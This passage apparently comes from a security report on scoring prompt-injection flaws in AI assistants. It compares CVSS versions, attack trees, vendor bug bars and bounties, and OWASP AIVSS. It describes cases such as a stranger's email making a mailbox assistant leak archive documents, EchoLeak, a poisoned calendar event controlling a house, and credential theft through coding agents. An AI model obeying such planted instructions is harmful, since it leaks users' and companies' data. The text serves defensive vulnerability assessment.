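Low complexity is the safer choice here, because a better-written email might succeed more often than the testers' did. If assessors scored a low success rate as high complexity, a less skilled test team would make the same assistant look more secure. FIRST also tells assessors to assume the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses and default defences. High complexity would be easier to justify if every attack depended on something the attacker couldn't arrange or learn, such as an unusual document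 appearing in the search results. Either way, the report should give the success rate and number of trials beside the score, because a two-value metric can't convey them.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023 and removed the scope metric. Sysdig, a security company, describes scope as one of the least understood parts of the old version and says vendors applied it inconsistently. Assessors now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack harms, called subsequent systems.

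The new specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), bases the boundary on a "system of interest". This is a set of software with a coherent function and set of security policies, which a customer would recognise as one product or service. A component that exists only to serve another counts as part of the same system, so an archive built solely for the mailbox assistant would be part of the vulnerable system. An archive that the whole company uses is more likely to be a subsequent system.

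Microsoft and NVD could still disagree about EchoLeak under these rules, since one could treat Microsoft 365 as a single system and the other could treat Copilot and SharePoint as two. But their vectors would show where each had placed the stolen data, while "scope changed" shows only that the assessor saw a boundary somewhere. GCVE's record has no version 4.0 score for EchoLeak, so nobody can yet compare how the two would use the new metrics.

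The new version also deals more directly with the other disputes:

| Disputed point | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage outside the flawed product | One set of impacts, with scope changed or unchanged | Separate impacts for the vulnerable and subsequent systems |
| A user's routine question | Interaction is none or required | Interaction is none, passive or active |
| An attack that works only sometimes | High complexity is arguable | The number of attempts doesn't affect complexity, but may indicate an attack requirement |

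Passive interaction covers limited, involuntary contact with the attacker's material. One of FIRST's examples is using a website altered to display malicious content. An employee who asks for a summary of a mailbox containing a hostile email is in much the same position. Active interaction requires a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a security warning.

In CVSS 4.0, attack complexity covers getting past security measures, and FIRST states that it doesn't depend on how many attempts or how much time an attack takes. A separate metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the running system that the attacker doesn't fully control, including those that force several attempts. A model's variation from one run to the next seems to belong under attack requirements. A filter that blocks planted instructions belongs under attack complexity, at least if the attacker has to find a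 new way around it for each target. If the same wording gets through the filter at every company, low complexity is the more natural choice.

### Technical severity and local context

According to FIRST, the base score measures technical severity and assumes a reasonable worst case across many customers. In both versions, it ignores what a particular company's archive contains. A score of 7.5 could therefore seem far too high for an assistant that can reach only lunch menus and much too low for one that can reach merger plans. Other groups of metrics cover these local conditions, and FIRST expects the customer to supply most of them.

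In version 3.1, the temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether attack code exists and whether the vendor has released a fix. Microsoft's full vector for EchoLeak records an unproven exploit, an official fix and a confirmed flaw, which together reduce the score from 9.3 to 8.1. The environmental metrics let an individual organisation state how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability, and replace any base metric that doesn't match its own installation.

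The environmental metrics can change the score as much as the disagreement between Microsoft and NVD does. Under NVD's vector, a company that rates its need for confidentiality as low gets a score of 5.7. A high rating multiplies the confidentiality value of 0.56 by 1.5, giving 0.84, which raises impact to 5.393 and the score to 9.3. This equals Microsoft's base score, even though NVD's vector includes no scope change or integrity loss. A company that has cut the assistant off from all confidential data could set the modified confidentiality impact to none, which would reduce the score to zero because the vector has no other impact.

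This is a good reply for a product like Copilot, which has many customers with different data. It doesn't settle the dispute over EchoLeak, because scope and integrity are base metrics. It also depends on customers doing work that they may skip. FIRST acknowledges that vendors typically publish only base scores. If a customer enters nothing, version 4.0 assumes the worst case, that its need for confidentiality is high, whereas version 3.1 assumes medium.

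The division between base and environmental metrics is also awkward for an assistant that one company built for itself. The mailbox assistant has only one installation, so the testers don't need to imagine a range of customers. They know its permissions and can ask what the archive contains. They should give the client an environmental score along with the base score, because the environmental score matters most to the only customer.

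The company's choice to connect a public mailbox to a private archive doesn't lower the base score. FIRST tells the assessor to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, provided it is reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if it switches off security features or goes against the vendor's explicit instructions. A supplier that wants to blame the customer's configuration therefore needs to have warned against it in the documentation.

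The mailbox finding can still be rated anywhere from Low to Critical. With Microsoft's choices for EchoLeak, it scores 9.3. A sceptical assessor could instead mark user interaction as required, attack complexity as high and scope as unchanged. If the testers couldn't control which document leaked and the one that did was harmless, the assessor could also rate the loss of confidentiality as low. Together, these choices give a score of 3.1. A client who sees only the score can't tell which judgements produced it, so the report needs the vector and a sentence explaining each disputed choice.

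### CVSS scores in attack trees

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but an attack on an AI system may take several steps through different components. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) tried to score the whole attack. They modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads medical records and uses outside tools. For each of three harms (interference with medical procedures, leaked records and loss of access), they drew an attack tree, a diagram that branches from the attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it.

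Nagaraja and Bahsi give each step of an attack only the exploitability part of a CVSS 3.1 score, which they take from a comparable published vulnerability. The easiest step sets the score when the attacker can choose among several, and the hardest sets it when the attacker needs all of them. They score impact only once, at the attacker's goal, so that a stolen session that leads to leaked records isn't counted as damage twice.

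Their worked example is prompt injection that changes medical advice. The attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model, and there are five ways to do it:

| Way in | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's machine | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 |
| Steal an API key | 2.07 |

The easiest way in has an exploitability score of 3.89. Most of the five ways in have low complexity, so the method treats the injection that follows as low complexity too. That step also scores 3.89, and so does the whole route. Adding an impact score of 3.60 for a high loss of integrity gives a base score of 7.5. NVD gives EchoLeak the same score, although EchoLeak leaks data and this attack could lead to the wrong treatment.

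The trees are more useful for choosing defences. Strong multi-factor authentication reduces the exploitability of the account takeover from 2.84 to 1.23. Under the method's rules, this leaves the score for the whole route unchanged, because the attacker can still take over a machine. Protecting the machines reduces the exploitability of that step from 3.89 to 2.22. The easiest remaining ways in then score 2.84, and the base score falls to 6.5. For an owner who can afford only one of these measures, the trees show that protecting the machines is the better choice. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each control a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, infrastructure, running effort and inconvenience to users.

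Monitoring and logs don't reduce exploitability in this method, because they don't make it harder for a single attack to succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as a separate way to reduce risk. This is consistent with CVSS, but a company that compared defences by score alone would have no reason to invest in monitoring or logs.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also avoid the hardest judgement in the EchoLeak case, whether scope changes. They treat scope as unchanged throughout because, in their view, all three harms occur within the assistant's own security domain. If a hospital's records system counted as a separate authority, a leak of those records by the same route would score 8.6 instead of 7.5. Their tree for prompt injection starts with the attacker gaining control of the prompt channel, which fits a stolen account better than a mailbox that anyone can write to.

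Nagaraja and Bahsi describe exploitability as an estimate of feasibility and likelihood, but it doesn't behave like a probability. If an attacker needed three independent steps that each worked half the time, the whole attack would succeed one time in eight. In the tree, three equally exploitable steps score the same as one. The injection step would also score 3.89 whether planted text changed the medical advice in 15% of trials or 90%, unless an assessor decided that the lower rate made the attack complex.

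## How Microsoft, Google and other vendors rate prompt injection

CVSS leaves assessors to decide how much a score should change when an attack depends on a user asking a routine question, or works only some of the time. Some vendors narrow that choice by publishing a bug bar, a table that assigns a severity level to each type of flaw and consequence. Others run bounty programmes that pay a set amount for each kind of harm. Vendors write these rules for their own products, to decide what to repair first and whom to pay. Testers who work for other companies can borrow them, and a client that uses Copilot or Gemini should know them, because the vendor will judge any flaw in those products by its own rules.

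### Microsoft's severity levels

In its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker achieves and whether the victim has to do anything:

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions for that user | None, such as a "zero click" attack | Critical |
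| The same | Some, such as "one or more clicks" | Important |
| Only influence the model's output | Makes no difference | No level; Microsoft assesses content issues separately |

These levels are guidelines. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit but publishes no scale for it, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack that works about one time in seven would be rated a level lower. Whether a researcher gets paid can depend on the level. In December 2024, the Copilot bounty accepted only flaws that Microsoft rated Critical or Important.

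Microsoft's severity rating for prompt injection doesn't depend on how sensitive the stolen data is, although sensitivity does matter in other parts of the same classification. If an attacker extracts what another user typed into a model, Microsoft rates the flaw Important when the text is confidential and Low when it is general or public. Its example is a crafted input that makes the model reveal part of another user's input, and this is hard to tell apart from prompt injection. The same leak of confidential text could therefore be rated Important under one heading and Critical under another.

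Microsoft doesn't treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. That is a sensible default for company testers too, unless the prompt contains a password or customer data. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, accepted reports of prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information.

Content issues include hate speech, election falsehoods and help with making weapons. Microsoft decides only whether they are in scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. The decision depends partly on how detailed the model's answer is and whether the same information is available elsewhere.

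This division leaves a gap for business assistants. Suppose a stranger's email distorts a summary, and an employee relying on it pays a false invoice. The company has lost money, but the injection gets no severity level because the attacker only influenced the model's output. Google's earlier rules handled this better because they covered injection into any tool whose response someone uses to make decisions that directly affect the victim. A company writing its own bug bar should include a similar rule.

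### Google's categories and payments

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. The programme covers issues in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists the programme's eight categories as S1, S2 and A1 to A6.

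The top category, S1, consists of "rogue actions", which change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. OODAloop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the example of an earlier flaw that let a poisoned calendar event open smart shutters and turn off the lights. The next category is leaks of sensitive data without the user's approval. The remaining categories include phishing through Google's own sites, model theft, lasting manipulation of the victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of features and denial of service.

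Payments also depend on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers:

- **Flagship:** AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications, which include Gmail and Drive.
- **Standard:** AI features in AI Studio, Jules and the non-core Workspace applications.
- **Other:** most other AI integrations in Google products.

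Reporting a rogue action earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and up to $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting a leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for either type of product and up to $10,000 for one in the third tier. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single payment to $30,000. The amounts alone are a poor measure of severity, since the reward for the same flaw can be lower in a less important product.

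Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* puts the maximum reward at $5,000 for phishing, model theft and context manipulation. Context manipulation is the category closest to planting instructions in an assistant's memory. A researcher who only shows that instructions can be planted can earn at most a quarter of what a rogue action in a flagship product pays, so researchers have a strong incentive to show what the planted instructions can do.

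SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but TechRadar lists prompt injection among the flaws it covers. Both could be right if the exclusion applies only to direct injection, where users change the output of their own sessions. Google calls the excluded problems "content-related issues", and a poisoned calendar event that controls someone's house clearly goes beyond content. Google's earlier rules were more explicit. Under them, Google accepted injections that were invisible to victims and changed the victims' accounts or assets, but rejected jailbreaks in the reporter's own session.

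### Google's reasons for the exclusion

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained why Google had left jailbreaks out of the earlier programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say whom it harms. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which could make it impossible to fix them all.

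Reported attacks can also be hard to reproduce, including indirect injections. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who can't get a reported attack to work and don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. To rule out a rate that low, they would need about 300 failures in a row. Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led the product team to make a change, a rate similar to that across its other bounties.

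*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds a practical reason why Google wants users to report harmful content through the product's feedback button. The button also captures the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a reasonable way to collect thousands of examples of bad output, but it offers nothing to a researcher who has spent weeks on one of them.

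Google's 2026 changes mostly affected programmes separate from its eight AI categories. SecurityWeek reports that researchers found some rewards for Chrome browser flaws had fallen to a tenth of what they were, and that Google was phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme in October. Google said many of the automated submissions were invalid. Such a surge in reports would give any vendor a reason to demand proof of harm.

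### OpenAI, Anthropic and 0DIN

OpenAI (2026) started a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps".

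OpenAI's 50% rule saves a lot of work because an attack that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. But the rule excludes less reliable attacks that would eventually succeed against a target that allows repeated tries. OpenAI also doesn't define what counts as one try.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Researchers must supply a working proof of concept. Anthropic pays once for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause, and may pay $100 for a report if its only response is to describe the risk in its documentation. Researchers report jailbreaks to a separate address, and those who apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement can join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

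The single-payment rule excludes more reports the more broadly Anthropic defines the underlying cause. Anthropic seems to define it more narrowly than the model's general inability to separate instructions from data, which would make every injection in every product share one bounty. It is working on a broad repair for attacks that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, and warns that it will probably close a new report as a duplicate if that repair would stop the attack. This groups reports by repair, much as testers can group successful attacks into one finding when one change would stop them all.

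Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN buys flaws in several companies' products. 0DIN's *Program Scope* sorts prompt injection in applications by the kind of access the attacker gains:

| What the injection achieves | Payment |
|---|---|
| Reads and discloses data it shouldn't | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Writes, changes or deletes data | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| Runs commands or acts on other systems | $5,000 to $15,000 |

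0DIN treats an attack that affects only the model's output as a flaw in the model rather than the application. Like Google, it ranks unauthorised actions above leaks. A company might reasonably reverse that order. A law firm, for example, could probably recover more easily from a deleted draft than from the publication of a client's file.

### The mailbox case under these rules

None of these programmes would accept a report about the mailbox company's own assistant, so the comparison has to assume that each vendor built the assistant itself. The facts of the 40 trials stay the same.

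The attacker has taken data that belongs to someone else, so the level under Microsoft's rules is Critical or Important, depending on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. On a literal reading it does, as it does under CVSS 3.1, and the level is Important. But Microsoft illustrates interaction with clicks, which suggests that the victim has to do something with the attacker's material. The employee never opened the hostile email or followed a link in it, so on that reading the attack is zero-click and the level is Critical.

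Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak supports a Critical rating, since it recorded no user interaction even though that flaw apparently also required the user to ask a routine question. This is only one example of how Microsoft applied CVSS, and its later scores for similar flaws varied. Critical is still the better rating for the mailbox assistant, because being careful would not have protected the employee. If the assistant produced morning summaries automatically, the flaw would be Critical whether or not a routine question counts as user interaction.

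Google's definition of a leak avoids this question because it depends on whether the user approved the disclosure. The employee approved only a summary, so the mailbox attack would fall into Google's second category and could earn up to $15,000 before bonuses if the assistant were part of Gmail. A reporter might argue that sending an unrequested email is itself a rogue action, which would raise the limit to $20,000. The argument would be worth making because a single Google panel chooses the highest reward available across the company's security and abuse tables. However, the disclosure would count as a leak only if the document were sensitive, a condition that Microsoft's table does not set for injection.

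| Rules | Result for the mailbox attack | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical or Important | Whether a request for a summary is interaction |
| Google | Second category, or possibly the first | Whether the document is sensitive and who approved sending it |
| OpenAI | Below the threshold | A success rate of 15% |
| 0DIN | Disclosure of data, $1,000 to $5,000 | What the attacker obtained |
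| Anthropic | No explicit rule | Whether the fault lies in the product's code or the model's response |

The OpenAI result shouldn't reassure the mailbox company. If each summary has a 15% chance of causing a leak, a leak is more likely than not after five summaries, and a busy office might produce that many in a morning.

### Vulnerability or route

All of these vendors reward reports based on an attack's consequences, and most would reject one showing only that a model follows planted text. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, sets a baseline priority for each type of flaw. The March 2025 version of its taxonomy puts prompt injection at P1, the highest of five levels, alongside SQL injection (Bugcrowd, 2025). Excessive agency, where a model has more power than it should, gets P2. Reviewers can change these priorities, but the baseline treats the injection itself, rather than its consequences,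 as the main problem.

People who rate by consequence regard prompt injection as a route to a vulnerability. Any product that gives a language model outside text is somewhat susceptible to planted instructions, so rating that susceptibility alone would be little help in deciding which product to repair first. The finding would also stay open indefinitely, because no vendor can yet remove the cause. Vendors can limit what an injection leads to, for example by removing a tool or requiring approval before data leaves.

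Those who call prompt injection itself a vulnerability can reply that it remains one even without a complete fix. It gives an attacker's text control over software that the owner never intended to allow, and any later damage depends on that control. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) partly explains why the argument persists. AI flaws often involve probabilistic behavior, and they fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

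In a December 2025 NCSC post, David C calls prompt injection a new class of vulnerability in applications. He attributes it to a design error in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content, then rely on the model's response as though a firm boundary separated the two. On this account, the vulnerability exists before anyone has stolen anything, and it is in the application as much as in the model.

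But he doesn't expect developers to remove it, because he sees a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, so the owner has to manage the remaining risk. If the system can't tolerate that risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model. He therefore treats injection as a vulnerability when deciding whether to build a system, and as a matter of likelihood and impact once the system exists.

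When a vulnerability combines with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious type of flaw, Microsoft rates it as the more serious type in its separate classification for Windows. By the same reasoning, the assistant's tools for searching and sending mail raise the severity of the mailbox injection, even though neither tool has a bug. This reasoning counters a supplier's possible objection that it is responsible only for a harmless quirk because the tools work as designed. The supplier and the customer might still have to share the repair.

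### A weakness that nobody has exploited yet

Rating by consequence can cause a company to lose track of a weakness that later becomes serious. Suppose the mailbox assistant originally had no sending tool, and testers found that a stranger's email could distort its summaries. Under Microsoft's rules, that finding gets no level, so a company that records only rated findings would have no record of it. A year later, another team adds the sending tool, sees no open security issues and puts the assistant back into service. The same weakness now leaks documents. A bounty programme wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't have paid for a report of the original weakness.

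The missing record can also hide how many vendors share a problem. The researcher Aonan Guan used indirect prompt injection to steal credentials through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. All three companies paid him, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. Customers on older versions had no advisory to alert them, and their vulnerability scanners couldn't flag the flaws without a CVE.

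Guan had demonstrated serious harm, and Anthropic's score was close to the maximum, so the severity rating worked. The vendors then failed to tell their customers. The case is often used to argue against rating by consequence, but it is better evidence of poor disclosure. The $100 payment matches the amount Anthropic's current policy sets for reports that lead to a documentation change, so a critical score evidently didn't guarantee a large reward or a public notice. Disclosure has been better for other vendors and products. EchoLeak, for example, received a CVE even though customers had nothing to install.

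The case partly supports the original objection. Three companies had similar weaknesses in similar products, and each handled its own report separately. A fourth company with a comparable agent would have learned nothing from them until Guan spoke publicly.

Giving every injection a P1 rating would keep the weakness on record, but it would also put a top-priority entry on the company's list for every assistant that reads outside text, even one that can only suggest a newsletter title. The company could never close these entries, and security staff would soon learn to ignore them, including the one for the mailbox assistant.

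It is better to rate the harm an attacker could cause, even if nobody has demonstrated it yet. Under David C's method, testers judge impact as if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, so they don't need a working attack. The original mailbox assistant gets a low rating, because a stranger could distort a summary but had no way to receive a document. The rating rises once the company adds the sending tool. The method will sometimes overstate the danger, since a filter or an approval step might stop the attack, so testers should report which consequences they produced and which they only inferred.

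Severity levels should therefore be based on consequences, but a company should record the weakness before it has any. The record can be a single entry, with no severity level, that lists the outside text the assistant reads and the tools it can use while reading it. Whoever approves a tool for sending messages could then see from the entry that, with this tool, instructions in a stranger's email could make the assistant send data out of the company.

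## AIVSS: a score that adds the agent's powers to the flaw

An entry that lists an assistant's tools shows the owner what an injection could lead to, but not how it ranks against the company's other problems. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to provide that ranking with a numerical score. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The same flaw therefore scores higher in an agent that sends email on its own than in one that only drafts replies.

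The project's leader announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still current in July, according to *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026). Anyone planning to use AIVSS should check for a newer release, because the change from version 0.5 to 0.8 was large enough to move a flaw from Medium to Critical.

### The ten factors

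The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Structured input only | Natural language for finding information | Natural language directly drives actions |
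| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs |
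| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex networks of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or run code it writes |

Some of these factors are easy to score for the mailbox assistant. It sends email without approval and acts on natural language, so autonomy and language both get 1. It has one account, works alone and can't modify itself, so three factors get 0. The other five are debatable. For example, searching an archive and sending mail could count as tightly limited tools or broad ones, and the score for opacity depends on how good the logs are. A reasonable assessor could reach any total from 4 to 6.

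It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. OWASP introduces them as capabilities of the system, but its worked examples often score them by their relevance to one scenario. In the supply-chain example, the language factor gets 0 because the attack is in the code, regardless of what the agent's users type. In the impersonation example, criminals use a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive. The factors there describe the criminals' agent, so the victim's company can't reduce the score by restricting its own agents.

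### The formula

The final score combines the factors with three other inputs:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, and *F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. *T* defaults to 0.97 and *M* to 1 unless the assessor has evidence for another value. OWASP rules out CVSS 3.1 scores as inputs, so an assessor would have to rescore EchoLeak under CVSS 4.0 before using the formula.

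The middle part, called the uplift, fills some of the gap between the base score and 10. A flaw with a lower base score leaves a bigger gap, so a powerful agent can raise its score by more.

In OWASP's goal-manipulation example, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant a little at a time, until it gives inaccurate results. *B* is 2.1 and *F* is 6.5. The gap is 7.9, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1. A flaw that CVSS rates Low has become High. The result is quite sensitive to the inputs:

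| Change to the example | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | High |
| Self-modification at 0.5 instead of 1 | 6.7 | Medium |
| Factor sum of 3 instead of 6.5 | 4.4 | Medium |
| Strong mitigation | 4.7 | Medium |
| Theoretical flaw with no known exploit | 4.7 | Medium |

OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state", but under OWASP's own scoring guide, 1 is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or can generate or run code. An agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets 0.5, which seems the closer fit. With a score of 0.5, the example would be rated Medium.

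OWASP also gets the base score wrong. It marks user interaction as active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but in CVSS that metric is about people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise *B* above 2.1 and reduce the agent's share of the final score, so the example overstates how much of the danger comes from the agent.

Version 0.5 instead averaged the CVSS score and the agent score, so a low agent score could lower the overall score of a severe flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used that version to score 48 threats, only eight of which reached the High band. In one of its calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies an agent score of about 4. If the factors are comparable, the same inputs give 9.3 in version 0.8. A company that tracks its scores over time would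 therefore have to recalculate the old ones.

### The case for scoring the agent

OWASP argues that an agent's powers multiply the harm a flaw can do. It compares the same SQL injection flaw, with a CVSS score of 8.0, in a passive reporting tool and in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor. The flaw could lead to much more damage in the agent. Under the formula, a factor sum of 5 is enough to make this flaw Critical.

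The argument is sound, as the mailbox assistant showed when it gained a sending tool.

OWASP describes the scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring how far apart they are. Assessors should therefore treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical, but not 6.8 and 7.2, which fall on either side of a severity boundary. They should also never average scores across findings.

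This advice prevents some false precision but makes the boundaries between severity levels more important. In the goal-manipulation example, a half-point disagreement about one factor decides whether the finding is High or Medium. OWASP tells assessors not to do arithmetic with the formula's results, but the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings and combines them with a CVSS score, which is also ordinal.

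The most useful advice is for findings with a low CVSS score and a large uplift. For these, OWASP tells owners to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw, for example by giving it fewer tools, a shorter memory or more human oversight. Restricting the agent is often the only repair available for prompt injection. Even an owner who distrusts the final score could use the list of factors as a starting point, for example to ask why an assistant needs memory across sessions.

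### When nearly every finding is Critical

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks, with *T* at 0.97 and no mitigation. The last column below applies the strong mitigation value to the same examples:

| Example | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
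| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

CVSS ratings for these ten examples range from Low to Critical, with three rated Critical. AIVSS scores all ten between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are Critical. Those seven include an attack that shuts off a city's water supply and an outage that an attacker causes among downstream agents through a customer service agent. If assessors treat all Critical scores as equivalent, they can't use AIVSS to decide which of the seven to repair first.

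The formula causes this compression. With a factor sum of 9 and *T* at 0.97, the score before mitigation simplifies to 8.73 + 0.127*B*. A flaw with a CVSS score of 4 gets 9.2 and one with 8 gets 9.7, so a four-point difference shrinks to about half a point. In such an agent, every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical.

OWASP could reply that an agent this powerful, with no effective safeguards, is an emergency whatever the flaw, and that the owner should restrict it before doing anything else. That is fair if the company has one dangerous agent among many safer ones, but it doesn't help a team that has already decided to keep the agent running and has 30 flaws to fix. The CVSS scores would separate those flaws better, but OWASP tells practitioners to prioritise by the AIVSS ranking.

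This problem is smaller for less powerful agents. With a factor sum of 5, in the middle of the mailbox assistant's range, the same two flaws would score about two points apart. All the examples have factor sums of 6.5 or higher, so they show the method where it is worst at separating flaws.

The ten factors in AIVSS can never lower a score, although a closer look at a system's surroundings often justifies a lower one. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that checked 9,967 High findings against the cloud environments they came from. The agent changed the rating of 75% of them, and about half its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the resource with the flaw. These were ordinary cloud findings, so the proportion may differ for AI systems. Still, an assessor who learns that an agent's archive contains only public documents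 should be able to lower the score.

Another weakness is that the formula weights all factors equally. An agent that sends money without approval gets one point for autonomy, the same as an agent with a long memory gets for persistence. OWASP has a table of the factors that matter most for each core risk, but the formula doesn't use it.

### What mitigation does to the score

Mitigation is the only input that can take a score below the CVSS base. The score before mitigation can't exceed 10, so a finding with strong mitigation can't exceed 6.7, which is Medium, however bad the flaw and however powerful the agent. A finding with partial mitigation can't exceed 8.3, so it can't be Critical. The choice among three values for *M* can therefore change the score more than all ten factors together.

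Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4. All seven Critical examples fall below their CVSS scores in this way, yet OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". A charitable reading is that it is a floor only before mitigation. A CVSS base score doesn't depend on one company's safeguards, so a protected system may deserve a lower score. But a client who has read that CVSS is the floor will be surprised to see a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 rated 6.6, and the report should explain why.

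The sizes of the reductions are guesses so far. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. It justifies the value by arguing that no safeguard can remove all the risk from unpredictable agents. That argument supports a lower limit for *M*, but not 0.67 in particular.

Nor is it clear when a safeguard belongs under *M*. Suppose the mailbox leak has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7 and the assistant has a factor sum of 6, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.7. The company then requires an employee to approve every outgoing email:

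| How the assessor counts the approval step | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy falls from 1 to 0 | 8.5 | High |
| Autonomy falls, and approval is also partial mitigation | 7.0 | High |
| Autonomy falls, and approval is also strong mitigation | 5.7 | Medium |

OWASP reserves the strong rating for safeguards validated under real operating conditions. That should rule out most approval steps, given how consistently Microsoft's red team got past them. An assessor who hasn't tested the step on the people who approve the emails should leave *M* at 1.

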